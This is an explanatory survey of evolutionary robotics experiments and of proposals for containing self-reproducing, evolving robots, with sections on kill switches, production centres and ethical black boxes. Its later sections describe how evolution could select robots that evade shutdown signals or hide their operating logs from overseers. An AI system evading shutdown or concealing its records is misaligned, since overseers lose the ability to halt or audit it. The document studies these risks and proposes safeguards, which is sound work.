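The Brandeis robots earned energy by reaching a lamp, and their energy determined whose genes spread. In 2012, Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues tested mEDEA, an algorithm that has no score, in *Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation*. They designed it for robots that must work in surroundings nobody can describe in advance, where it is hard to know what to reward.

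### How mEDEA works

Every robot starts with a random genome and runs the same loop:

1. The robot drives for a fixed period under its current controller. It broadcasts its genome over a short range the whole time and stores any genomes it receives.
2. At the end of the period, it deletes its own genome.
3. It picks one of the stored genomes at random, mutates it and lets the result take over.
4. It empties its store and starts again. If it received nothing, it has no genome to run, so it stands still until a passing robot supplies one.

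The draw in step 3 does not depend on how well a controller drives, so selection comes entirely from the meetings in step 1. Because each robot deletes its own genome, a genome survives only as copies in other robots. A controller that keeps its robot moving among the others therefore leaves more copies than one that gets its robot stuck in a corner. In simulation, this was enough for robots to evolve steering and obstacle avoidance.

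The pressure disappears if every robot meets every other robot in each period, because then all genomes are equally common. The physical arena was small enough for this to happen, so the researchers limited each robot's store to the first 17 genomes it received. This limit favoured controllers that led robots to meet others quickly.

### Twenty e-pucks and an artificial sun

The physical experiment took place at the Bristol Robotics Laboratory, with up to 20 e-pucks in an empty arena of 280 by 230 cm. An object called the sun was at one end. Each robot received the sun's direction and distance as inputs, but reaching it brought no energy or other benefit. A generation lasted about 70 seconds, long enough for a robot to cross the arena.

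After 21 preliminary experiments, the researchers ran eight with 20 robots and similar settings. The one they describe in detail used 19 robots because one had broken down earlier. At first, 14 to 18 robots were active and many headed for the sun. After about seven minutes this shared behavior collapsed, and the number of active robots fell to eight. It then rose until all 19 were active, most of them near the sun. When a person moved the sun to the other end after about 23 minutes, some robots got lost and stopped, leaving 14 active, but the number soon recovered to 18.

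The sun was useful only as a meeting place. Once some robots gathered there, a robot whose genome steered it towards the sun met more robots and spread more copies of that genome. Shared habits varied across the other seven runs, and sometimes there was none. A tester who watched one run therefore could not have predicted what the same software would do in the next.

The hardware caused problems too. The infrared sensors reliably detected obstacles only within 1 cm, partly because the e-puck's body is nearly transparent, and the researchers concluded that the sensors could be disregarded. When robots collided, they often lost contact with the others until they moved apart.

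Small populations can also die out, when no robot has a genome left to pass on. To avoid having to step in, the researchers added a restart rule under which a robot that had been inactive for five generations, or about six minutes, gave itself a new random genome. The rule also removed the only condition in which mEDEA stops by itself. Cutting off communication would otherwise halt every robot within two generations, but under the rule each robot would restart after about six minutes and drive under a random controller for one generation in every six. These predictions follow from the algorithm, and the researchers did not test them.

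The robots evolved without central control, but the experiment relied on central equipment. An overhead motion-tracking system located the robots, and software used their positions to determine which were close enough to exchange genomes over WiFi. A server combined the position data with each robot's own logs, including its gene values. The researchers could also log in to any robot from a computer on the network. They built this system because starting, stopping and recording a large swarm by hand is impractical. Runs lasted 30 to 45 minutes, depending on how fast the robots drained their batteries. The paper describes no emergency stop and no rule for ending a run if the robots behaved badly.

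### When spreading competes with working

In a hypothetical swarm, 20 robots have to collect tokens. Ten carry genome A, and each of these collects 10 tokens per generation but meets only two other robots. The other ten carry genome B, and each of these stays in the crowd, meets six robots and collects 2 tokens. The genomes do not mutate, and the robots mix well.

In the first generation, the A robots hand out 10 × 2 = 20 copies and the B robots 10 × 6 = 60. Three quarters of the stored genomes are therefore B, and a random draw puts B in control of about 15 robots. The expected numbers then develop as follows:

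| Generation | Robots with A | Robots with B | Tokens collected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 120 |
| 2 | 5 | 15 | 80 |
| 3 | 2 | 18 | 56 |
| 4 | 0.7 | 19.3 | 46 |

The swarm loses more than half its output, although nothing has malfunctioned.

One remedy is for robots to send each genome's score with it and to pick genomes with probability proportional to score. How fast a genome spreads then depends on its meetings multiplied by its score, which is 2 × 10 = 20 for A and 6 × 2 = 12 for B, so A now spreads faster. B would again spread faster if it met more than five times as many robots as A, so a task score reduces the advantage of meeting others without removing it.

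Most of the research on this balance uses simulation. Fernández Pérez, Boumaza and Charpillet (2014), in *Comparison of Selection Methods in On-line Distributed Evolutionary Robotics*, gave 50 simulated robots one of two tasks, driving without hitting obstacles or collecting food items. They compared four ways of choosing from the stored genomes:

- always take the one with the best score
- favour higher-ranked ones
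- pick two at random and take the better one
- pick one at random, as in mEDEA

Even mild selection for the task quickly produced good performance, and stronger selection improved it further, especially for collecting food. Designers of evolutionary programs usually avoid very strong selection because it makes the population too uniform. The researchers suggest that a swarm can tolerate it because each robot chooses from a different small set of genomes. The larger benefit for food collection makes sense, because driving fast and straight already brings a robot into contact with others, while finding food may not.

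They changed mEDEA in two other ways. Each robot alternated between driving while broadcasting and standing still while listening. If robots broadcast and listen at the same time, one that spins on the spot passes its controller to every better robot that drives by. Each robot also kept its own genome among the candidates, so an isolated robot never stopped for lack of one.

Another approach is to make communication use energy. In *An Investigation of Environmental Influence on the Benefits of Adaptation Mechanisms* (2018), simulated robots gain energy from tokens, lose it by moving and communicating, and are scored on the balance. *Evolution of a Functionally Diverse Swarm via a Novel Decentralised Quality-Diversity Algorithm* (2018) aims for variety instead. Its robots broadcast a whole archive of the best genomes they have tried. This would make a harmful genome harder to remove, because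 copies could remain in archives after it had stopped controlling any robot.

### Thymio robots that share what they learn

Robots that evolve by mating can also learn individually. Heinerman, Rango and Eiben (2015), in *Evolution, Individual Learning, and Social Learning in a Swarm of Real Robots*, combined the two on Thymio II robots, small wheeled machines made for education. Each robot inherited which sensors its controller could use, and learned the controller itself partly by trial and error and partly by receiving controllers from other robots. In related work by the same group, six Thymios took no more than an hour to evolve the ability to forage, without any simulation.

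In *Importance of Parameter Settings on the Benefits of Robot-to-Robot Learning*, Heinerman, Haasdijk and Eiben (2019) tested one form of sharing in simulation. Each robot keeps its own set of controllers and tries them one after another. It then receives the best controller from another robot chosen at random, and replaces its own worst controller if the received one has a higher score. For almost all the settings tested, robots that shared learned faster than robots that learned alone. Sharing could also reduce the number of very bad controllers.

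Comparing scores keeps out controllers that did badly on other robots, which mEDEA's random draw does not do. But the score was measured on the sender, so a controller that scored well may still drive the receiver badly if the receiver has a worn motor or a different sensor layout. This problem shows up only when the receiver runs the controller.

Each simulated robot had its own arena, and the robots shared only their controllers. The same arrangement on hardware would prevent collisions between robots, but a fault learned in one arena could still spread to all the others. The simulator also moved a robot to a random place if it was driving against a wall when a new trial began. On hardware, a person or a fixed routine would have to move the robot.

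### Controllers that a person can read

Evolving controllers on physical robots requires slow trials, and bad controllers can damage the robots. Jones, Winfield and colleagues tackled both problems in *Onboard Evolution of Understandable Swarm Behaviors* (2019) by giving nine e-puck robots enough computing power to simulate the whole swarm while driving. Each robot, called an Xpuck, evolved a population of 256 controllers in its own simulator and exchanged the best ones with the other robots. Every two minutes, it loaded its current best controller to drive with.

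The robots had to push a blue frisbee towards the left wall of a 2 by 1.5 m arena with walls 20 cm high. The score was the frisbee's average speed in that direction, as a fraction of the robots' top speed of 13 cm/s. Over 20 runs of 16 minutes each, the final score averaged 0.21 in simulation, but the real swarm averaged only 0.085 in the last two minutes. In four runs, the frisbee moved away from the left wall on average during those two minutes.

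Jones and colleagues tested each of the 20 runs separately and found a significant difference between simulation and reality in only two. However, the real score was lower than the simulated score in 19 runs, which would be very unlikely by chance. Simulation removed many bad controllers before they reached a robot, but a reality gap remained.

Each controller was a *behaviour tree*, a branching set of rules that the robot works through from the top several times a second. Some branches check a condition, such as whether something blue is visible, and others set the direction of travel. A *sequence* runs its branches in order until one fails, so it can express "if this, then do that". A *selection* runs its branches in order until one succeeds, so each branch is a fallback for the one before it.

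Evolved trees contain a lot of dead wood. The tree that the researchers analysed had 134 nodes, many of them in branches that could never run. A program removed whatever had no effect and left nine nodes. To check the program, the researchers simulated the original and shortened trees and compared the logs for any difference. The short version amounts to three rules:

1. If the infrared sensors detect an obstacle, turn away from it.
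2. Otherwise, if something blue is straight ahead, drive forward while turning gradually when facing left. When facing right, don't advance.
3. Otherwise, circle anticlockwise and turn towards anything blue that comes into view.

Rule 1 was a fixed routine that the researchers placed above every evolved tree. They added it because collisions are hard to simulate, but it also kept robots apart. The robots could push the frisbee only because it was too low for their infrared sensors to detect, and they would have pushed any other object of that height too.

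The shortened tree shows that a robot pushes the frisbee only when facing left, which explains why the frisbee tends to go that way but not how well the pushing works. In simulation, a single robot often pushed the frisbee in a circle, while two robots kept correcting each other and moved it steadily left. The researchers found this by running the tree, because the effect depended on the two robots and the fixed avoidance routine acting together. They also simulated swarms of different sizes and found that, up to seven robots, performance rose faster than the number of robots.

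Being able to read the tree also let them improve it. Changing four numbers by hand raised the simulated score from 0.27 to 0.30.

In a University of Bristol announcement, Winfield called the system transparent and said that "its decision making process is understandable by humans". The paper supports this for one robot's rules, using one tree that the researchers analysed after the experiment, but it does not show that someone could predict a swarm's behaviour by reading its trees. No one had to approve a tree before a robot loaded it, and an operator who wanted to check them would have had two minutes to read up to nine new trees.

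A readable controller would help less if it changed while running. Van Diggelen (2025) evolved rules for *Hebbian learning*, in which the connections in a neural network grow stronger or weaker depending on the activity of the units they join. This learning alone made robots in a swarm behave differently from one another. To predict what one robot would do next, a tester would need its current connection strengths as well as the rule it started with.

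The Xpuck experiment had the best records of any discussed so far. The logs included positions, sensor data, the ancestry and simulated score of every controller, and the full text of the best trees in each generation. A central computer could start, pause and halt the robots. The researchers paused them whenever they needed to reset the frisbee to the middle, and each pause stopped both the motors and evolution. Each run ended when the computer halted the robots after 16 minutes. The paper does not describe what the robots would have done if they had lost their connection to the computer.

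### Applying a safety checklist for swarms

Hunt and Hauert propose ten questions for engineers to answer before they deploy a swarm:

- Is this an ethical use of a swarm, and is it legal? (questions 1 and 2)
- Can someone analyse its failures? (3)
- Can users prevent unwanted behaviour? (4)
- Could it cause physical harm? (5 and 6)
- Could its behaviour make the operation unsafe? (7 and 8)
- Could someone hack or subvert it? (9 and 10)

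The last three topics each get two questions, one about individual robots and one about the swarm, because robots that are harmless alone can cause harm together. In Hunt and Hauert's warehouse example, the robots might together block an exit. The checklist is preliminary, and its creators tried it out on imaginary swarms. Abeywickrama and Wilson (2023) propose a more formal process, AERoS, for assuring the safety of swarm behaviour, and illustrate it with a robot-run public cloakroom.

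The e-puck and Xpuck experiments do well on questions 3 and 4, since both had detailed logs and remote access for researchers. The robots were so small that a single one was unlikely to cause physical harm. The swarm question is harder for mEDEA. Hunt and Hauert warn that floating robots could damage boats or the harbour if they all gathered in one place, and want software safeguards against this. Most of the e-pucks evolved to gather in one place, and mEDEA rewards this in any swarm where crowding leads to more meetings between robots.

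mEDEA also has a security weakness because, like the Brandeis algorithm, it accepts genomes from any sender. Adding task scores creates another, because a sender can report a false score. If robots always take the genome with the best score, one falsely high score is enough to get a genome selected by every robot that receives it. Hunt and Hauert suggest a "swarm signature" that lets robots recognise members. This would block genomes from outsiders, but not from a member whose faulty sensor inflates its score. The Xpucks were better protected against false scores because each one kept retesting the controllers in its population, including imported ones, in its own simulator.

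For questions 7 and 8, Hunt and Hauert recommend thorough testing and, where possible, formal verification (mathematical proof that a program meets its specification). But none of the ten questions covers whether the robots' behaviour will change after the engineers have answered them. Each of the 20 active e-pucks received a new controller every 70 seconds, so an untested controller took over somewhere in the arena every three or four seconds. Nobody could repeat the checklist at that rate. However, the Xpucks' collision avoidance routine stayed the same whichever tree was running beneath it, so engineers could test it once and the result would remain valid as the trees evolved, at least for obstacles tall enough for the sensors to detect.

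## Robots that build evolved robots

In the experiments described so far, people decided how many robots there were and what bodies they had. A few laboratories have since let evolution design the bodies too, and have had machines build some of them. For safety, limits on production therefore matter as well as limits on behaviour.

Robots that build evolved robots are rare. In Robohub's *Robot bodies and how to evolve them* (2015), Alan Winfield wrote that only a handful of physical robots had evolved bodies. He described two ways to evolve robots entirely in hardware. An "evofactory" would use automated machinery to build each generation, while pieces of "smart matter" would mate and replicate without a factory. Most systems that researchers have built since then are closer to the evofactory.

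### From genome to working robot

A factory for evolved robots has to carry out six steps:

1. **Decode.** A program turns the genome into a design that lists the parts, their positions and often the motor settings.
2. **Check.** The program works out whether the factory can make this design, and rejects or repairs it if not.
3. **Get the parts.** A 3D printer makes the plastic pieces. Motors, batteries and processors come from a store because, as *Robot Evolution* explains, no printer can yet produce a complete working robot.
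4. **Assemble.** A robot arm or a person puts the parts together.
5. **Load the controller.**
6. **Test.** The robot attempts its task and receives a score.

The second step rules out many designs. Angus, Buchanan and colleagues (2023) note in *Practical hardware for evolvable robots* that a simulated robot has unlimited energy and can have parts of any size with no internal components. A physical robot may be impossible to assemble or may overload its own power supply. They call the designs that hardware can support the *viable phenotype space*, where a phenotype is the robot that a genome specifies. This problem is separate from the reality gap, which is the difference between a robot's behaviour in simulation and in the real world. A more accurate simulator would narrow that gap, but it would not help a robot arm attach a wheel it can't reach.

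The check is also the earliest point at which engineers could enforce a safety limit, such as a maximum weight or number of motors. In the systems below, its purpose was to avoid wasted or broken robots.

### An arm that glued cubes together

Brodbeck, Hauser and Iida (2015), in *Morphological Evolution of Physical Robots through Model-Free Phenotype Development*, automated most of this cycle with an industrial arm they called the "mother robot". The team, from Cambridge and ETH Zurich, gave it two kinds of cube. Active cubes were 6 cm wide, weighed 160 g and contained a motor, a battery and a small processor. Passive cubes were 3 cm wooden blocks weighing 30 g.

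The arm glued up to five cubes together, carried the finished robot to a test area and started its motors by Bluetooth. An overhead camera measured how far it moved in eight seconds, or four in later experiments. The robots had no sensors, and their controllers had only two settings per motor, how far it swung and when in the cycle it started.

The genome was a list of genes, each an instruction for the arm to turn the unfinished robot, pick up and orient a cube, and glue it on top. Most genomes therefore described something the arm could do, but a program still checked every new one. The robot needed at least one motor, had to balance at every stage of construction, and could not have a motor positioned to hit another cube. It also had to weigh no more than 550 g, or it would slip out of the gripper. This limit allowed three active and two passive cubes (540 g), but not four active cubes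 (640 g).

About 19% of mutations to valid one-gene genomes failed the check, as did about 55% of mutations to three-gene genomes. The program retried after each failure, so producing a valid mutant of a three-gene genome took about 2.2 attempts on average (1/0.45).

The weight limit contained the robots only by accident, and it would rise as soon as someone fitted a stronger gripper.

The researchers ran five experiments, each with ten generations of ten robots, for a total of 500. About 96% of construction attempts succeeded, and a robot that the arm failed to build scored zero. Between the first and last generations, the average speed of the three best robots rose by 44% to 139%, depending on the experiment.

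People took every robot apart and cleaned off the glue, so the arm depended on them for cubes. In the fifth experiment, the researchers switched off two of the automatic checks, those for balance and collisions, to allow more varied bodies. A person instead steadied wobbly robots during construction, inspected each finished one and disabled any motor that might hit something. This experiment produced the widest variety of bodies.

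### One child from two parents

In the Robot Baby Project at Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, the parents were working robots that shared a pen and initiated mating themselves. *Real-World Evolution of Robot Morphologies* (Jelisavcic, De Carlo and colleagues, 2017) describes the two initial robots, a blue "spider" and a green "gecko", made from printed blocks, motorized hinges and a small computer. The pen measured 2.2 by 3 m and had wooden walls to stop the robots from escaping. Few other barriers in this literature are explicitly intended for containment.

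Each robot first had to learn to walk while an overhead camera tracked its progress. Thirty attempts took 20 to 30 minutes. Once a robot got close enough to two red lamps in a corner, it counted as an adult and began to broadcast requests for a mate. When two adults agreed to mate, they sent their genomes to a server, which combined them and mutated the result to produce a third design. The genome did not include walking skills, so a child would have to learn to walk for itself.

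People printed and assembled the parts, which took about a day per robot. Each robot had only one possible partner, so it accepted that partner automatically. The pair produced one child with parts in both parents' colours. Jelisavcic and colleagues describe this as a demonstration of a single reproductive cycle and did not try to create an evolving population.

In separate walking trials, an average of 1.5 motors broke per run. The researchers nevertheless thought that 100 robots in a month would be feasible if they used more printers and made parts in advance. They expected at most 40 robots to be active at once, in an arena of about 80 m².

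### RoboFab

The Autonomous Robot Evolution project, which involved several British universities and Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam, set out to automate printing and assembly in a factory called RoboFab. Each robot has a printed plastic skeleton and ready-made "organs", such as wheels, joints and sensors. A "head organ" holds the processor and battery.

Angus and colleagues describe how the arm assembles a robot. The arm pushes the head into the skeleton while the skeleton is still stuck to the printer, then uses the head as a handle to pull the skeleton free. It puts the robot on a stand, clips on the other organs and plugs their cables into the head. The finished robot receives its controller wirelessly.

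Buchanan, Le Goff and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Unified Framework for Software-Hardware Integration in Evolutionary Robotics*, report that printing a robot's skeleton takes just over four hours on average, and removing it takes about 25 minutes because the print bed has to cool. Attaching the other parts takes three to six minutes. They expect to build about ten robots a week.

RoboFab's arm has no camera and relies on fixed positions. Of 20 assemblies, 11 had no fault. In four, the arm failed to grip a part, mostly because a person had put the part in the wrong place. Cables caused faults in three others, the stand caused one, and a lost message caused one. If faults occur independently, RoboFab would build five robots in a row without a fault only about 5% of the time (0.55⁵). One fault can also cause others, so a person has to watch.

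Feedback would probably help robots assemble other robots. Buchanan and colleagues describe a system for the EMERGE modular robots in which a camera on the robot arm reads a tag on each module, and magnets pull the modules into line. However, *EMERGE Modular Robot* used test robots assembled by hand, choosing the best from each of 30 simulated runs.

The 2024 experiment combined simulated and physical evolution. Each round went as follows:

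1. Ten separate populations evolved in simulation and produced 50 designs each.
2. From these 500, a program picked five that scored well and had unusual bodies, and the team built them.
3. Each physical robot explored a walled arena about 2 m across. Its score was the share of 64 floor tiles it visited.
4. The robot ran ten times with its simulated controller, tried 80 slightly different controllers, and ran ten more times with the best of those.
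5. The four top-ranked robots supplied the starting genomes for the next round of simulations.

The ranking used each robot's score and how varied its offspring would be. The second criterion helps evolution find new designs, but it also favours genomes whose offspring are harder to predict.

Four rounds produced 20 robots, five in each generation. With their simulated controllers, the physical robots scored higher in the second generation than in the first, but lower in the third. Buchanan and colleagues still see an upward trend when they compare robots of the same rank across generations, but the evidence is weak with so few robots. They call for longer runs and other tasks.

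### Why the reality gap differs from body to body

Engineers can measure the reality gap once and correct for it if a robot's body is fixed, but this is much harder when bodies evolve. Buchanan and colleagues compared six evolved robots that did about equally well in simulation, each visiting 14 to 18 tiles. On the real floor, the wheeled robots kept getting caught on the tile edges. The legged robots generally coped better, though their scores varied more from run to run.

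All six robots improved after trying new controllers, and the wheeled ones seemed to improve most. The timing of the test therefore affects which bodies reproduce. Selection would probably favour legs before learning and wheels afterwards.

Wyder, Bakhda and colleagues (2025) provide a clearer measurement in *Robot metabolism*, using Columbia University's Truss Links, bar-shaped robots that lengthen, shorten and join together with magnets. They timed four bodies made from these robots on a 10-degree downhill slope. The speeds below are in body lengths per crawling cycle, and the last column is calculated from them.

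| Body | Simulated speed | Real speed | Real speed as share of simulated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 0.355 | 0.207 | 58% |
| Triangle (three links) | 0.338 | 0.057 | 17% |
| Tetrahedron (six links) | 0.327 | 0.267 | 82% |
| Tetrahedron with a seventh link as a walking stick | 0.387 | 0.198 | 51% |

The triangle was slightly faster than the tetrahedron in simulation but less than a quarter as fast in reality. The simulated slope was hard and smooth, while the real one had carpet. The real triangle slid backwards and tended to get stuck when a motor shaft came loose. The tetrahedron could shift its weight so that its edges dug into the carpet.

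A correction measured on one body can be useless for another. If an engineer measured the tetrahedron at 82% of its simulated speed and applied that figure to the triangle, the predicted speed would be 0.28, nearly five times too high.

These experiments measured performance, and none included a safety test run in simulation and then repeated on each body. But a safety test depends on the same physics. Suppose two evolved robots stop 10 cm before a table edge in simulation. On a real table, one may stop in the same place while the other slides off because its wheels grip less well than the simulator assumed. The simulated test can still weed out bad designs, but each new body would need its own physical test before anyone relied on the result.

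All the Truss Link bodies moved more slowly in reality than in simulation. That error would be harmless for a speed limit, but a similar error in simulated friction could make a robot's stopping distance longer than predicted.

### Birth clinic, nursery and arena

In A.E. Eiben's EvoSphere design, published in 2015, robots come from a birth clinic, learn in a nursery and work in an arena, and they could be tested at each place. Jelisavcic and colleagues used a similar plan with different names, and wanted a single production centre partly so that the centre could have a kill switch.

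| Place | Proposed check | Closest thing built |
|---|---|---|
| Birth clinic | Every new robot comes from one facility, where people can stop production | The glue arm and RoboFab, both with human help |
| Nursery | A robot learns under supervision and must pass an examination before it may reproduce | In the Robot Baby Project, reaching the red lamps |
| Arena | Robots work, keep learning and choose mates, while broken or exhausted robots drop out | One mating in the Robot Baby Project, in the same pen as the nursery |

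*Real-World Robot Evolution* (2021) describes the nursery's examination, which measures how well a young robot performs. A robot that fails leaves the system without reproducing. The examination is useful because a child can inherit a body and a controller that do not suit each other, even if both parents worked well.

The examination has two weaknesses as a safety measure. First, Jelisavcic and colleagues suggest testing walking, obstacle avoidance, movement towards a target, recharging and recognition of other robots, but only obstacle avoidance comes close to a test for harm. Second, robots continue to learn in the arena without central supervision, so a robot's controller may soon differ from the one that passed.

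The arena is a poor final check because it removes only robots that break or run out of energy. A robot that damaged its neighbours without damaging itself would survive, and might benefit from having less competition.

According to *Real-World Robot Evolution*, nobody had built a complete system of this kind by 2021. RoboFab's later experiment added repeated generations of physical robots, but much of the evolution still took place in simulation, and a central program chose the parents. The full EvoSphere, in which many robots would live, work and mate together, remains a proposal.

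*Real-World Robot Evolution* also describes a more cautious use of the same machinery, a breeding farm. People would evolve robots in a mock-up of the place where the robots will work, such as a garden standing in for a rainforest. Once a design was good enough, they would halt evolution and manufacture copies. The copies sent into the rainforest would have a fixed design, so they could go through ordinary testing.

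### Robots that add to their own bodies

The Truss Links are closer to Winfield's smart matter because they join together without a factory. Wyder and colleagues use "robot metabolism" to mean that a robot grows by taking in parts from its surroundings or from other robots, without help from outside machinery.

Each link weighs 280 g and can extend from 28 to 43 cm. In the main experiment, six loose links formed a triangle and a three-pointed star. These two shapes then joined and folded into a tetrahedron. The tetrahedron picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick, which made it about two-thirds faster downhill.

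Wyder and colleagues also demonstrated a repair. Each link has a fixed routine that releases its magnets when its battery runs low. A tetrahedron connected to a spare link, shed its "dead" walking stick, which rolled down the slope, and then lifted the spare into place. In another experiment, a finished tetrahedron reached through a slot in a platform and lifted a flat arrangement of links so that they could form a second tetrahedron.

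A person controlled the links from a keyboard in all these physical experiments, sometimes by starting short programmed movements. The team made 37 attempts at the folding step while they adjusted the course and the operator learned the controls. The first success came on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment. Lifting another robot into shape worked in three of the last ten attempts.

To find out what would happen without an operator, Wyder and colleagues gave simulated links random commands in 2,000 runs of 20 minutes each. The flat shape that precedes the tetrahedron appeared in 44.3% of runs, but the tetrahedron never did. They argue that it would have appeared eventually, since a person had managed to make one. That shows it is possible, but with no successes in 2,000 runs, the chance per run is probably below about 0.15%.

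These experiments involve growth, repair and assisted construction, but not evolution. The links have no genome that a new robot could inherit with changes, and no selection takes place among the resulting robots. A tetrahedron that helps make another tetrahedron is assembling a copy from identical parts.

The ability to take in parts still matters for containment because it lets a robot change its body after leaving the birth clinic. If a robot passes an examination as a triangle and later becomes a tetrahedron, the earlier result is little evidence that its new body would pass. A future system that combined this ability with evolution would need to repeat its checks whenever a robot's body changed, or use a fixed routine to prevent unapproved connections.

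The researchers want robots to maintain themselves. In Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots*, laboratory director Hod Lipson acknowledges that self-reproducing robots bring to mind "some bad sci-fi scenarios", but argues that robots will have to look after themselves because people won't be able to maintain all the robots they come to rely on.

### Which limits on reproduction would last

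Automation is meant to remove the limit set by human labour, which would have a larger effect than the assembly times suggest. RoboFab takes about four and a half hours per robot and would run during working hours, partly because someone has to watch it. If it could run unattended day and night, one printer could supply about 37 robots a week instead of ten, but nobody would be there to notice if a new robot looked dangerous.

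Spending more on equipment shortens the time needed to build robots. Buchanan and colleagues estimate that building 1,000 robots would take 23 months with one RoboFab and one printer, but four months with two RoboFabs that had three printers each. Smaller robots and reused printed parts would cut the time further.

Better equipment would make some unbuildable designs buildable. Brodbeck and colleagues generated 1.25 million random genomes and calculated how varied the resulting bodies would be under different restrictions. Their diversity index, roughly the number of distinct types of body, was 8.9 with every restriction, 23.2 without the need to balance during construction, and 35.6 with no restrictions. A more capable factory would therefore give safety testers a wider range of bodies to test. Other limits, such as battery power, would remain however the robots were built.

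The stock of motors and processors is the limit that factory automation affects least. If RoboFab's robots needed eight motors each, like the spider in the Robot Baby Project, 96 motors would be enough for 12 robots, which is one day's output for the larger set-up that Buchanan and colleagues describe. Recycling old robots would supply parts for replacements, but the population couldn't grow without new parts.

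This limit may not last. *Robot Evolution* suggests that printers will eventually make processors, batteries and motors, and *Real-World Robot Evolution* describes a factory on another planet that would turn soil and gases into printing material. Neither exists, so for now a factory that makes evolved robots depends on deliveries of parts, which people can stop without relying on the robots or the factory.

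## Proposals for halting machines that reproduce and evolve

Several researchers have considered how people could halt a population of robots that no longer depended on deliveries of parts, or that had spread beyond one building. Their proposals are designs and arguments that nobody has tested on a freely reproducing population of robots, because none exists. *How to prevent the robot replication apocalypse*, in Science News Explores, describes robots that build copies of themselves without a person directing the work. People still have to make the parts, so Hod Lipson says in the article that runaway replication isn't an issue.

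### Kill switches and freeze switches

In 2012, Eiben and colleagues used the term *runaway evolution* for uncontrolled population growth, perhaps accompanied by new and unwanted features. As a precaution, they considered keeping experiments in secure laboratories, as researchers do with dangerous germs. But they also hoped for robot companions in people's homes and medical nano-robots inside patients, which have to work outside a laboratory. For these they proposed a kill switch that would let human supervisors shut down the whole system whenever they thought it necessary.

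They left the design of the switch open. Their examples came from synthetic biology, where engineered cells can carry "suicide genes". They warned that evolution might produce a way around a switch, and called this the Jurassic Park problem, after the story in which dinosaurs engineered not to breed do so anyway.

Suppose a radio signal shuts down 98 of 100 robots, and the other two miss it because their genomes put a metal plate over the receiver. If those two reproduce, their offspring will probably have covered receivers too. Each use of the switch therefore selects for resistance unless it stops every robot. Operators would have to find every robot that failed to stop before letting the others resume. This follows from how selection works, but nobody has observed it in robots.

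With the freeze switch, Eiben and colleagues wanted to recognize when the robots had acquired the required properties and then stop their evolution without shutting them down. They discussed it as part of steering a design process, not as a safety device. It would still help safety testers, because test results stay valid longer if the robot stops changing. But if a population were already dangerous, the switch would offer no protection, because those robots would keep running.

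### Three risks and the controls proposed for them

Eiben returned to the subject in 2021 with Ellers, Meynen and Nyholm. Their paper, *Robot Evolution*, describes engineers moving from designing robots to designing a process that designs robots. The robots could do harm without human-level intelligence, because large numbers of simple ones could work together, as ants and wasps do.

The paper distinguishes three risks:

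- **Multiplication.** The robots reproduce so fast that they use up space, energy or raw materials, like a plague of locusts.
- **Maladaptation.** Selection for a task produces harmful ways of doing it. Robots that need building stone might take houses apart, for example, or robots that need rubber might cut up car tyres.
- **Domination.** The robots become better than people at anticipating and arranging things, and end up running people's lives as parents run a child's. Nobody need come to physical harm, but people would lose some of their autonomy.

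Maladaptation has small precedents in the experiments with physical robots, such as the Brandeis robots that reached the lamp in reverse. Domination has none.

The first proposed control is to allow reproduction only in one or a few production centres. Staff could count the robots, limit how many the centre builds per day, and test each one before release. They could also inspect a new genome and delete it before anyone builds the body. A kill switch at the centre would stop all reproduction.

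That switch would leave every existing robot running, so it would not be a kill switch in the 2012 sense. A centre that built ten robots a week, the rate expected of RoboFab, would have released about 260 after six months. The switch would not fully freeze these robots either, because any that learn on the job would keep changing their controllers.

The second proposed control is prediction, in which computer models would forecast where evolution was heading so that people could intervene early. *Robot Evolution* acknowledges that this is not possible at present, and that there may be fundamental limits to forecasting how evolving robots will interact in environments that are not fully known. It points out that weather and epidemic forecasts are useful without being exact. However, those forecasters can check their models against long records of real weather and epidemics, and no such record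 exists for evolving robots. The mEDEA e-pucks also behaved differently between runs, so a forecast might give only the probability of each outcome.

The third control comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who calls it *value loading*. Engineers would build certain goals or aversions into the robots, such as having no drive to reproduce outside the centre. But evolution can alter an aversion just as it can any other inherited feature. The paper therefore calls for values that mutation cannot change, and for thorough screening of newborn robots to confirm that they still have those values.

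Screening at birth, like the examination in EvoSphere's nursery, cannot catch changes that happen later. Staff would have to repeat the screening throughout the robot's life, which is much harder once the robot is working in a mine or a rainforest.

*Robot Evolution* also expects the robots to evolve ways around the controls, which people would therefore have to keep adjusting. The paper considers it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the centre, but suggests controlling the supply of an essential ingredient as a precaution. It considers robots more likely to stop sharing their operating data. Selection could produce this without any robot intending to hide anything. For example, if staff remove every robot whose log shows a collision, a robot with a broken logger survives just as well as one that never collides. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes requiring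 a data recorder in every robot.

### A flight recorder for robots

Winfield and Jirotka (2017) introduced the idea of the recorder in *The case for an ethical black box*. They proposed that every robot should carry the equivalent of an aircraft's flight data recorder, so that investigators could find out how and why the robot caused an accident. They call it "ethical" because they think leaving it out would be unethical.

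Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, turned the proposal into a draft standard. The standard is voluntary, unlike the recording duties in European machinery law. The recorder stores sensor readings, the commands sent to each motor, the positions the motors actually reached, and the robot's decisions, with the reasons for them if possible. Each record includes the date and time, and new records overwrite the oldest when the memory is full. An aircraft recorder typically keeps 17 to 25 hours of data and a car's as little as 30 seconds, according to Winfield, Winkle and colleagues (2020), in *Robot Accident Investigation*.

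Data flow only from the robot to the recorder, which must not affect how the robot operates. This rule suits evolving machines particularly well, since some of Layzell's evolved circuits worked only while an oscilloscope was connected. According to the draft, the rule conflicts with another of its aims, because a robot that consults its own recorder to answer the question "Why did you just do that?" breaks the rule.

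The draft has two gaps for evolving robots. First, it lists no field for a genome, a set of connection strengths or a robot's parents, so the log could show what a robot did without showing which controller was running. Manufacturers may add their own fields, which could fill this gap. Second, recorders overwrite old data, so one that keeps a single day of data would have lost any record of a harmful mutation that arose a month before an accident. A separate permanent log of changes would solve this, and for simple controllers it would take up almost no memory. A Brandeis genome would fit into two bytes, though large neural networks would need far more.

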